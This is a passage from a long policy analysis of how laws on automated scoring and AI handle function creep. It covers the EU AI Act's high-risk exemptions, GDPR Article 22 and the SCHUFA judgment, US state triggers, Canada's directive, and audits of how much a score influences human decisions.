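At first the program produces a yearly chart of average marks in each subject, without naming any teacher or pupil. The European Commission interprets the entry on evaluating learning outcomes as covering evaluations that contribute to decisions about a student's education. The Commission excludes a comparable tool that studies trends in the level of education students go on to. The chart is therefore probably not high-risk, and the company wouldn't need an exemption. A program that only calculates averages may not be an AI system under the Act.

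The next version flags unusual marks, such as several low marks from a teacher who has always been generous with similar work on the same assignment. A second teacher then reads the essays and decides whether to change the marks. This use is very close to an example in the draft guidelines, and the Commission would exempt it as long as the first teacher had finished marking.

It is less clear whether flagging marks amounts to profiling the teacher. The Commission says a similar tool for checking benefits officials' past decisions isn't profiling if it doesn't evaluate the officials. But it treats a tool that looks for deviations in recruiters' decisions as profiling when the tool also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A message that eight essays have unusual marks probably isn't profiling. A message that Ms Jansen has become a harsher marker is much closer to an evaluation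 of her work, although the program could produce both messages from the same calculation.

Next, the school uses the program for re-marking. If the program proposes the new marks, it falls outside exemption (c) and is high-risk if those marks count towards a final grade. If a second teacher re-marks the flagged essays without a suggested mark, the exemption can still apply, provided the review is proper. But suppose the school allows the second teacher only four minutes for an essay that took the first teacher fifteen. The company may have classified its program correctly, because its instructions called for a full review. The school's review still falls short, and the draft guidelines don't cover the consequences.

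Finally, the head teacher uses the number of flags in each teacher's annual appraisal. Annex III also lists systems that monitor or evaluate workers' performance, and the European Commission says this includes ratings and appraisals that go into employees' files, whether or not they affect pay. Using the program to evaluate individual teachers is also profiling, so no exemption is available. A company that sold the program for appraisals would clearly be selling a high-risk system.

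The flags would also be poor evidence for an appraisal. The program compares a teacher's current marks with her past ones, so it won't flag a teacher who has always marked unfairly and may flag one who has just started marking fairly.

### When the deployer changes the purpose

Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer who changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The school would then have to document and test software whose code it may never have seen. The original company generally has to supply information and technical access. But under Article 25(2), it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A careful company will include such a clause, which could leave the school with a provider's duties but without the information it needs to fulfil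 them.

Article 25(1)(c) may not apply to the head teacher, because she hasn't modified the program. On a literal reading, she hasn't modified its intended purpose either. The Act defines that purpose as the use specified in the provider's documents, which is still checking marks. She has used the program for something else, which fits the definition of misuse.

There are good arguments for a broader reading. Article 25(1)(b) already covers people who substantially modify a high-risk system, whereas (c) mentions only a change of purpose. Point (c) also names deployers, who rarely write sales material or technical documentation for the systems they buy. If only a written change counted, a school that adopted a formal appraisal policy would take on a provider's duties, while one that drifted into the same practice would not. That would reward the kind of unacknowledged change that makes function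 creep a problem.

The broader reading seems more persuasive, but it doesn't settle when a purpose has changed. A head teacher who glances at the flags before one difficult meeting has probably not given the program a new purpose, but one who consults a spreadsheet of flags before every appraisal probably has. If her use grows gradually from the first to the second, there may be no particular day on which the school became a provider, and nobody there may have noticed that the question had come up.

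The European Commission says it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that give more detail on when each of these situations arises. It had apparently not published them by early December 2026. The guidelines could settle much of this by stating whether a deployer can change a system's intended purpose through use alone and, if so, how regular that use has to be.

Other parts of the Act don't fill the gap. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, but deployers of exempt systems have no equivalent duty, so the tools classified as needing little control are the easiest to expand without permission.

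Authorities can check exemptions mainly by checking the provider. A provider that claims an exemption must record its reasons, including why the system doesn't profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database. Under Article 80, authorities can re-examine the classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules. If the company described its marking program honestly, an inspector would find nothing wrong with its paperwork and would have to visit the school to learn about the appraisals.

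### Postponed dates and unfinished guidance

Most of these rules don't apply yet. The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. This regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

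Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. Some countries hadn't set up the authorities they needed, and the technical standards that would help companies comply weren't ready. The standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). When Parliament's research service updated the timeline in October 2026, the bodies had published one standard, on how providers should manage quality, and were still working on the rest.

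The classification guidelines are late too. According to the law firm Arendt, they were due on 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May, and closed its consultation on 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines were apparently still a draft in early December, so the answers above for the marking program could change.

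Under a further concession, the high-risk rules will generally apply to systems already on the market only after a significant change in their design. The European Union clarified in July that a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off date can keep selling the same model under this concession while the design stays the same. The concession could matter a great deal for function creep, because a system can go from flagging claims to stopping payments without any change in its design. A deployer that became a new provider under Article 25 might lose the concession, but that depends on the same unsettled question about changing a purpose through use. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

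One of the postponed duties does cover how a system is actually used. Some deployers of high-risk systems, including public bodies, will have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, and update the assessment if relevant circumstances change. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that this duty applies from 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. A benefits office that began to stop payments automatically would presumably have to revise its assessment. The school with the marking program might never write one, because it would first have to recognise that its program had become high-risk.

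### Too much or too little

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to pause parts of the Act for two years, complaining that its rules were unclear and overlapping. There was some evidence that the rules were unclear. In 2023 the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business uses of AI under the proposed law. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and couldn't classify the other 40% with confidence. Lawmakers have changed the text since then, and the Commission's draft contains many worked examples, so the share of unclear cases may now be smaller. The results may also reflect appliedAI's interests and its choice of which uses to classify.

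Civil society groups have mostly worried about the opposite. In 2023, more than 100 of them asked lawmakers to remove the exemptions, arguing that a company shouldn't decide whether its own product is high-risk if it saves money when the answer is no. The argument continued when the Commission proposed, in the Digital Omnibus, that providers should no longer have to register systems they had exempted. The EU's data protection authorities objected. The final law kept registration but reduced the information providers must supply.

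The companies and their critics can both be right, because a system's declared purpose only roughly indicates how much harm it can do. A tool that profiles job applicants but barely affects whom a recruiter calls has to meet the high-risk requirements. A marking program with an exemption does not, even if a head teacher later uses it to force someone out of a job. Adding duties for every high-risk system would increase the burden on the profiling tool and still leave the marking program exempt.

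Lawmakers could extend the Act to foreseeable uses, as they did in one part of the Digital Omnibus. That part bans AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this, and also systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A similar rule could make the marking program high-risk unless the company took precautions against its use in appraisals, such as hiding teachers' names from the head teacher.

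Almost any record of work can help a manager judge staff, so a rule covering every foreseeable use could classify much ordinary office software as high-risk. The ban on sexual images avoids this problem because it covers a narrow kind of output that is harmful whoever uses it. Flags on unusual marks can be harmless, depending on who uses them, so a rule for them would probably have to name the foreseeable uses that matter most, such as dismissing staff.

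### Medical devices in the United States

US medical device law has used declared purpose for much longer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product according to its intended use. It infers that use from the manufacturer's labels, advertising and other statements, and from the circumstances in which the product is sold. A manufacturer that wants to market a device for a major new use generally needs the FDA to review it again. But under a rule the FDA revised in 2021, it won't treat a use as intended merely because the manufacturer knows doctors use the device that way.

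Doctors have more freedom than manufacturers. Federal law doesn't restrict a doctor's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition in a genuine doctor-patient relationship, including "off-label" uses that the FDA hasn't reviewed. This allows doctors to help patients who have no approved treatment. It also allows them to use treatments without good evidence, at least for drugs, where they have a similar freedom. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that 21% of US prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that about 73% of those had little or no scientific support.

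The reasons for trusting doctors to prescribe off-label mostly don't extend to employers or benefits agencies, so the head teacher's use of the marking program isn't equivalent. A doctor decides about one patient at a time, owes that patient a professional duty of care and can be sued for malpractice. The patient can usually refuse. The head teacher is applying a policy to all her staff, as their manager, and they may not know about it.

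A 2016 US law also exempts software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. Its maker must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The FDA therefore generally regulates software for urgent decisions, when a doctor may not have time for such a review. But the exemption depends on how much time the maker expected doctors to have, so a hospital that doubled its doctors' caseloads could remove their chance to check the software without changing its legal status.

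In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on this exemption. The 2022 version had reserved the exemption for software that offers a doctor several options, partly because doctors may be more likely to defer to a single answer. The FDA now says that it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under the European Commission's draft, by contrast, a system that recommends a specific result can't use the exemption for preparatory tasks, however easy it is for a person to review the reasons.

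The FDA's approach makes sense if doctors check the reasons, since adding worse options to the list wouldn't help them. But the software has to identify the only appropriate option before a doctor has examined the case, so a mistake would also hide the alternatives from her.

The 2016 law also excludes software for the administrative support of health care facilities, including software that handles claims and eligibility for benefits. A hospital's billing department could start deciding coverage with a recovery forecast that doctors had used to plan treatment, a change like the one alleged for nH Predict. The FDA might then be less able to regulate the tool, even though the tool's mistakes would be more expensive for patients.

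## Laws that depend on a score's influence on the decision

Whether a law applies can instead depend on how much a score affects a decision, whatever the score's maker says it is for. Such a law could cover a head teacher who uses a marking program to appraise her staff, even if nobody has rewritten the program's instructions. It is hard to find out how much a score matters, because the organisation that knows most about this is usually the one that would have to comply.

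### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

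Companies that only sell scores could argue that this rule didn't apply to them because their customers made the decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, made that argument to a woman known as OQ after a lender turned her down. It told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The regional data protection authority took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

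In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 requires a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a serious enough effect. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses a consumer's loan in almost all cases if her score is too low, so the score played a "determining role" and its effect was serious enough.

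The Court also closed a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scores, because it would have made no decision. The bank couldn't explain them either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates them. OQ would have had a right to an explanation but no way to obtain one. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that, after the judgment, the credit agency must comply with Article 22 as well as the lender. An agency whose customers draw strongly on its scores must stop producing them automatically unless an exception applies. The Court sent the case back to Wiesbaden for a ruling on whether German law provided one.

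### What "strongly" leaves open

The Court didn't say how often a lender has to follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it, so a bank that refuses 70% of low scorers might or might not qualify. The Court took the phrase "in almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court's findings, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, and did not examine any lending records.

The phrase also describes only how often a low score and a refusal occur together, so it has the same weakness as the override rate. The judgment works well enough for a bank with a fixed minimum score, where the score clearly causes the refusal, but it is harder to apply to a loan officer who reads the whole file and usually agrees with the score.

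It was also unclear whether the judgment covers an organisation that produces a score for its own staff. The worry about explanations mostly disappears in that case, because one organisation has all the information. The worry about evasion remains, because the organisation could still describe the score as preparation for someone else's decision. Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to the national employment service's algorithm for assessing jobseekers, which the service had called a mere second opinion. A lower court had accepted that counsellors made the decisions, but the higher court sent the case back for findings on how far the algorithm's results determined what the counsellors did in practice.

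In March 2025 a regional court in Bamberg, Germany, ordered SCHUFA to pay a claimant €1,000 in damages over its automated scoring. Claims like this depend on how a particular lender or phone company used the score, and the claimant usually has no way to find that out.

### The right to an explanation

If a score counts as an automated decision, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained what this means in another credit case, in which an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (Recent developments in European Consumer Law, 2025).

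According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. The agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, but doesn't have to hand over its algorithm. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, because few people could use it to find a mistake. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed without one disputed bill. If the agency claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests. Austrian law had generally allowed companies to refuse such requests to protect their secrets, but the Court held that a general exclusion like this conflicts with the GDPR.

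An explanation, like the American right to correct a consumer report, helps most when the data are wrong and less when the data are right but the score is a bad prediction.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it in a part of the Digital Omnibus separate from the AI rules that became law in July. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, complained that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The proposal would have let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision, making it easier to justify rejecting job applicants automatically. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, circulated a compromise text in February 2026. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, reported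 that this text appeared to drop the main changes to Article 22. The Council and the European Parliament must agree before any amendment becomes law.

### Six triggers

Other governments have chosen different words for the amount of influence that brings a score under their rules.

| Rule | Trigger | What a human reviewer changes | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision "based solely on automated processing", including a score on which a third party draws strongly | Real review takes the decision outside the rule, but a token check doesn't | May 2018 |
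| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision with no "meaningful human involvement" | Meaningful involvement takes it outside | February 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making | Review that passes a three-part test takes it outside | January 2027 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A hiring or promotion tool that "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decisions | Depends on how much weight the tool gets | Enforced since July 2023 |
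| US federal guidance on high-impact AI | Output that is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects | Doesn't take it outside by itself | April 2025, with a year to adopt safeguards |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Output that is a "non-de minimis factor" and affects the outcome | Doesn't take it outside by itself | January 2027 |

California's test, as described in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The UK law requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, but does not list requirements for the reviewer.

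In May 2026, the Colorado General Assembly replaced its 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect, with *Senate Bill 26-189*. Under the new law, an output can affect the outcome by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. Its definition covers most roles a score can have beyond recording, including ordering a queue. In Colorado, meaningful human review is mainly a remedy for people who get a bad result, whereas in California it can exempt a company from the rules altogether.

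The Colorado attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. In August the office offered two definitions of material influence. According to *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the first would have covered any output with more than a "trifling" impact, and the second only an output that was a "substantial factor". Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, wrote that the choice would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools. The office chose the second definition in a revised draft in October. This brought back the words "substantial factor", which the legislature had used in the 2024 law and had just replaced.

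### A 20-second look

Suppose an employer buys software that scores 1,000 job applicants and recommends rejecting 800 of them. A recruiter spends 20 seconds on each application and follows the recommendation 970 times (97%). If all 30 exceptions were applicants she advanced against the software's recommendation, she still rejected 770 of the 800 low scorers (96%). If all 30 were applicants she rejected even though the software had recommended them, she rejected all 800 low scorers.

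Colorado's law would very probably apply. Under the October draft, the state presumes material influence if the output concerns the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome is consistent with it. The employer could rebut this by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information, but that would be difficult after a 20-second review. The employer would have to notify applicants that it uses the software and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, describe the software's role in plain language. Rejected applicants could correct wrong facts about themselves, but not the score. They could also ask for a review by a trained person who considers the underlying evidence and doesn't default to the score, to the extent that this is "commercially reasonable".

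In the EU, the score probably counts as a decision under the SCHUFA judgment, since 96% is close to "almost all cases". A court would still have to establish how the recruiter used it, and the employer could argue that it needed automation to fill the job. (The AI Act would classify the software as high-risk because its provider sells it for hiring, even if recruiters ignored it.)

The answers in California and the UK depend on what the recruiter does in those 20 seconds. Recruiters often spend little longer than that on a résumé anyway, so a short look doesn't prove that the software made the decision. If she opens the résumé and checks the applicant's experience against the job, the employer can argue that her involvement is real. If her screen shows only a name and a score, she doesn't meet California's requirement to analyse other relevant information, and a British court would probably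 find her involvement meaningless. At many employers, the recruiter would do something in between.

Even when California's rules apply, an employer doesn't have to let applicants opt out or appeal if it uses the software only to assess whether they can do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. This comes close to requiring that the software be valid for its particular use. The UK generally allows automated decisions that don't rely on sensitive data, such as health records, as long as people can find out about the decisions, comment on them, contest them and get a human to intervene.

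New York City's law is the hardest to apply. The city's rules cover a score if the employer considers nothing else, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The recruiter has no written weights, and her following the score 97% of the time doesn't establish what weight she gave it. An employer that does write down its weights can choose them with the law in mind. It could give the score 30%, and experience and qualifications 35% each. The score would then appear to fall outside the law, because both other criteria have more weight. But if nearly all the applicants have similar experience and qualifications, the score still determines who gets an interview.

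The federal guidance wouldn't apply, because it covers only federal agencies. If an agency hired people this way, the score would probably be a principal basis for its decisions.

The narrower rules are easier to apply if the recruiter stops after the 350 highest-ranked applicants, because no human has been involved in rejecting the other 650. There would be a good argument that both Article 22 and the California regulations cover those rejections, although the employer might reply that the recruiter could have kept reading.

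### Why so few New York employers posted audits

New York City's law requires employers that use a covered tool to have an independent auditor check it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators had searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 posted audits and 13 notices.

Wright and colleagues called the problem "null compliance", because they couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. An employer that posts nothing may not use such software, may use it but have concluded that the score doesn't outweigh its other criteria, or may be ignoring a duty it knows it has. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, because employers judge for themselves how much the score counts and don't have to record that judgment publicly.

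Employers also have a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. A published audit costs money and may show that the software recommends Black applicants or women less often, which could help someone sue. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine only if the city investigates how its recruiters use the score.

Enforcement was also weak, so discretion over coverage probably isn't the whole explanation. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had relied largely on complaints, but applicants can't easily complain about a missing audit of software they don't know the employer uses.

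### The case for narrow triggers

Business groups want rules that apply only when software takes over a decision. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) objected that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's. Crenshaw warned that broad definitions could cover ordinary scheduling and attendance software, push small firms to give up useful tools, and force companies to follow different rules in each state.

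In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues that Colorado's presumption confuses correlation with causation. The presumption applies even if a careful reviewer and an accurate tool reach the same conclusion separately, so it "penalizes accuracy". Employers would have less reason to pay for careful review.

A presumption based on agreement would treat the two benefits offices compared earlier alike because their override rates were the same, even though the flags had caused 2 extra refusals in one office and 60 in the other.

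But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence. The employer has records of how long its recruiters spent on applications and what they opened, and it could hide some scores at random to see what changes. A rejected applicant has no such records and can't run that test, so if she had to prove that the score changed her result, she would almost always fail, even when it had.

Crenshaw has a weaker case for asking Colorado to confirm that the law excludes tools that apply thresholds people set in advance. That exclusion makes sense for a rule such as requiring a driving licence, because the employer would reject the same people without the software. But a person also sets the threshold in advance when a rule rejects everyone whose predicted performance is below 60, and there the software's score determines who is rejected. An exclusion that didn't distinguish between these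 rules could exempt tools that reject people on a score alone, while the law still covered tools that only advise a human decision maker.

### The case for broad triggers

Civil rights and privacy groups argue that companies will use any narrow trigger to avoid the rules. The privacy group EPIC submitted comments on the October draft with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. EPIC's Kara Williams testified at the public hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility". New York's experience supports this concern, since almost nobody outside the company can check an employer's claim that a score was only one factor among several.

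A narrow trigger also protects fewer people than it seems to. A score that changes 10% of a large employer's decisions may leave more people without a job than one that makes every decision at a small firm. If a disclosure rule applies only when software replaces human judgment, only the small firm would have to tell anyone about the score.

How much influence a score should need before a law applies depends on what the law then requires. Article 22 prohibits the decisions it covers unless an exception applies, so applying it to every score that slightly influences a reviewer would ban a lot of harmless software. Colorado mostly requires notices, explanations and a chance of review, which are much easier to provide when the score turns out to have made little difference. A low threshold is therefore easier to defend in Colorado than in the EU.

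### Influence as a legal test

Wherever lawmakers set the threshold for influence, the same score can be above it in one office and below it in another. A credit agency with 200 customers may be making decisions for the banks that refuse every low scorer and only advising the rest. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the agency's duties depend on which of these it is doing, but it may never see how its customers use the score. It could add a contract clause telling them not to rely heavily on the score, but this would protect the agency legally more than it would help borrowers.

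If a rule rewards independent review, employers can also make their review look better than it is by adding a box for recruiters to tick saying that they reviewed the application independently. Regulators could also make the opposite error and mistake careful review for careless review. Colorado's August draft described a complete reversal as a sign of meaningful human review, and Crenshaw objected that this might make confirming a decision look careless. He was right to object, since a reviewer who examines a correct decision thoroughly should confirm it.

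Colorado also makes developers' responsibilities depend on a tool's declared purpose. Developers have to supply information only if they marketed, configured or contracted the tool for use in consequential decisions, and under the new law they aren't liable for discrimination caused by uses they didn't intend. An employer that turns a training tool into a hiring tool would have duties to applicants but, like the school with the marking program, might get no help from the tool's developer.

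The law also excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", however much influence a tool has on the decision. Read broadly, this would exempt a tool that stops someone's benefits because it suspects fraud, but not one that stops them because it suspects an honest mistake. A narrower reading would limit the exclusion to controls that other laws require, such as identity checks.

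Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must give the company 60 days to fix it before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

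## Ways to keep rules matched to actual use

Any law that depends on how an organisation uses a score requires someone to check that use, and Colorado has budgeted for less than half of one full-time position. Most proposed remedies would therefore require organisations to record, declare or test how they use a score, so that a change in its role is easier to notice.

### Public registers

A public register lists the automated systems that government bodies use. To reveal function creep, an entry has to describe how a system's output affects people, and officials have to update the entry when that changes.

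The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) presents the register as showing where and how the government uses AI. But Das and colleagues found that entries describe the software and the efficiency it should bring, and rarely explain how departments train staff to interpret its output or how much discretion staff keep. For example, the border agency's SSAName3 tool flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. An entry like this could stay the same even if officers went from glancing at the flags to searching everyone it flagged. Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in the register, and outsiders can't tell how many of the others have nothing to list.

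Australia has had similar trouble. Government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to find or uninformative. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes a regulator that said it didn't use AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The regulator's statement could still be true if the calculation isn't AI, which is a good reason for registers to cover all automated decisions.

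Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* notes that Australian agencies face no penalty for failing to publish, and that British departments also left tools off their register. Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector AI* (2024) proposes a legal duty to submit entries and a link to the register wherever people deal with a tool. These measures would help more with missing entries than with outdated ones.

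### Canada's directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to publish an assessment of a system before using it, and to update the assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes.

The directive also covers advisory scores. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies when a system supports a decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final one. This includes showing an officer a score or sorting applications by complexity using criteria the software worked out. The directive would have applied to the hypothetical benefits tool once officers saw its flags.

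The department's duties depend on the likely impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and the total determines which of four levels applies. The table lists the duties for each level from the directive's 2023 text, which the government updated in June 2025.

| Level | Share of the maximum score | Who can make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
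|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Software alone | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Software alone | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Another 41 questions cover precautions, and a department that earns at least 80% of those points gets 15% off its risk score. Suppose a system scores 95 points, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. With the deduction it scores about 81 points, or 48%, and drops to Level II, which removes one of the main safeguards, the requirement that a person make the final decision. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. This seems backwards for the risk questions, because a department that hasn't investigated a risk gets the same score as one that has found it to be small.

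The guide's examples of changes that require a new assessment include better analytical capabilities, a different group of clients and use in another service. The list isn't exhaustive, so a new rule that stopped payment on flagged claims would probably count as a change of scope. Cutting an officer's review from half an hour to three minutes probably wouldn't count, although it could increase the score's influence more than a software upgrade would.

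Compliance was slow at first. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* reported that only two tools had been through the formal assessment. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18 published assessments. Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024) found 22 by August 2024. Nearly half concerned the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

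Comparing those 22 assessments with the 409 systems in the register doesn't give a compliance rate, because many of the systems only help staff with internal work or are still in development, and the directive doesn't apply to some bodies, such as the Canada Revenue Agency. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa suggested linking each entry to its assessment, which would let outsiders see what was missing. The counts may also be out of date, because *SCITUS* (2026) gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

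The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official in each department sign a report confirming compliance, to "increase and verify" it. The current assessment tool refers to a second reporting duty, so the government apparently adopted some version of the proposal.

### Who should report a new use

Canada requires the department that uses a system to declare changes. Lawmakers could instead require the provider to watch for new uses, since it deals with many customers and may notice when one of them connects the system's flags to a payment system. But a provider can't see that a head teacher brings flags to appraisals, or that officers now have three minutes to review each file. It also has little reason to look for new uses when they earn it money. To monitor use closely, it would have to collect more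 data about claimants or pupils, which could become a new source of function creep.

The deployer knows more, but its staff may not recognise a series of small steps as a change of purpose. It is easier to ask them at fixed intervals what happens to a flagged case before review, how many minutes a review takes, and how many flagged cases nobody reviewed. They can answer without deciding whether anything has changed. The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring*, guidance for British police forces, partly follows this approach. It advises forces to set limits that trigger retesting and a new ethics review, to retest regularly even if the tool stays within those limits, and to watch for suppliers' upgrades.

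Deployers should probably have the main duty, with providers reporting what they can see, such as upgrades and new connections to other software. The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on providers.

Contracts can support either duty by listing permitted uses. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) proposes that contracts in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, limit secondary uses of patients' data. The proposal has no results yet. To enforce such a clause, a vendor would generally have to discover that a customer had broken it and be willing to lose the customer. SafeRent's promise not to score voucher holders without outside validation is stronger, because the company made it in a settlement with tenants. Canada's directive also requires departments to keep the right to test proprietary software and to let outsiders audit it. A clause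 like that could have helped the school with the marking program.

### Expiry dates, logs and separate teams

If a score's authority has an expiry date, somebody has to decide whether to renew it. Suppose the benefits office has permission until 30 June to stop payments on flagged claims. After that, the tool can only flag claims unless an oversight body renews the permission, using evidence from the past year. If the body looks at how officers use the tool, it will probably find any changes that nobody declared. Returning the tool to its earlier role is better than switching it off, because an office that can't function without its tool will tend to get a renewal whatever the evidence. Canada requires scheduled reviews but lets departments choose how often to hold them.

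Logs can show whether people actually review automated decisions. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use them to find problems. A log of review times would immediately expose refusals as quick as Cigna's. Slower rubber-stamping is harder to catch because an officer can leave a file open without reading it, and a low override rate could mean either that the system is usually right or that officers aren't checking it.

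An office can also add test cases to find out whether officers defer to the flags. Airport security adds them by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of bags. If the benefits office puts false flags on copies of 50 claims that it knows are honest, and officers refuse 30 of them, that is good evidence that officers are deferring to the flags. No claimant loses money, because the claims are copies.

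Separating the people who run a monitor from those who decide cases also helps. If the payments manager sets the threshold, she can change it to meet a savings target. A separate team that reports to someone else could refuse. WISeR combines these roles, since one company runs the software, employs the reviewers and earns money from refusals. The evidence for separation is mostly indirect and comes from incentives like these. One drawback is that analysts who never handle claims may not learn why officers disagree with the tool.

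### An influence audit

Hiding the score at random, as described earlier, directly shows how much the score changes decisions, which none of these measures does. But the office needs enough cases to detect an effect that matters.

Suppose officers refuse 20% of flagged claims when they can't see the flag, and the office wants to know whether seeing it raises that to 30%. The office accepts a 5% risk of finding an effect where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise this large, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of claims it needs in each group is

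n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the bell curve for a 5% risk and 80% power. This gives about 290 claims per group, or 580 in all. With 400 flags a month, the office would have enough claims in about six weeks. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 claims per group, so a small audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that the flag has no influence.

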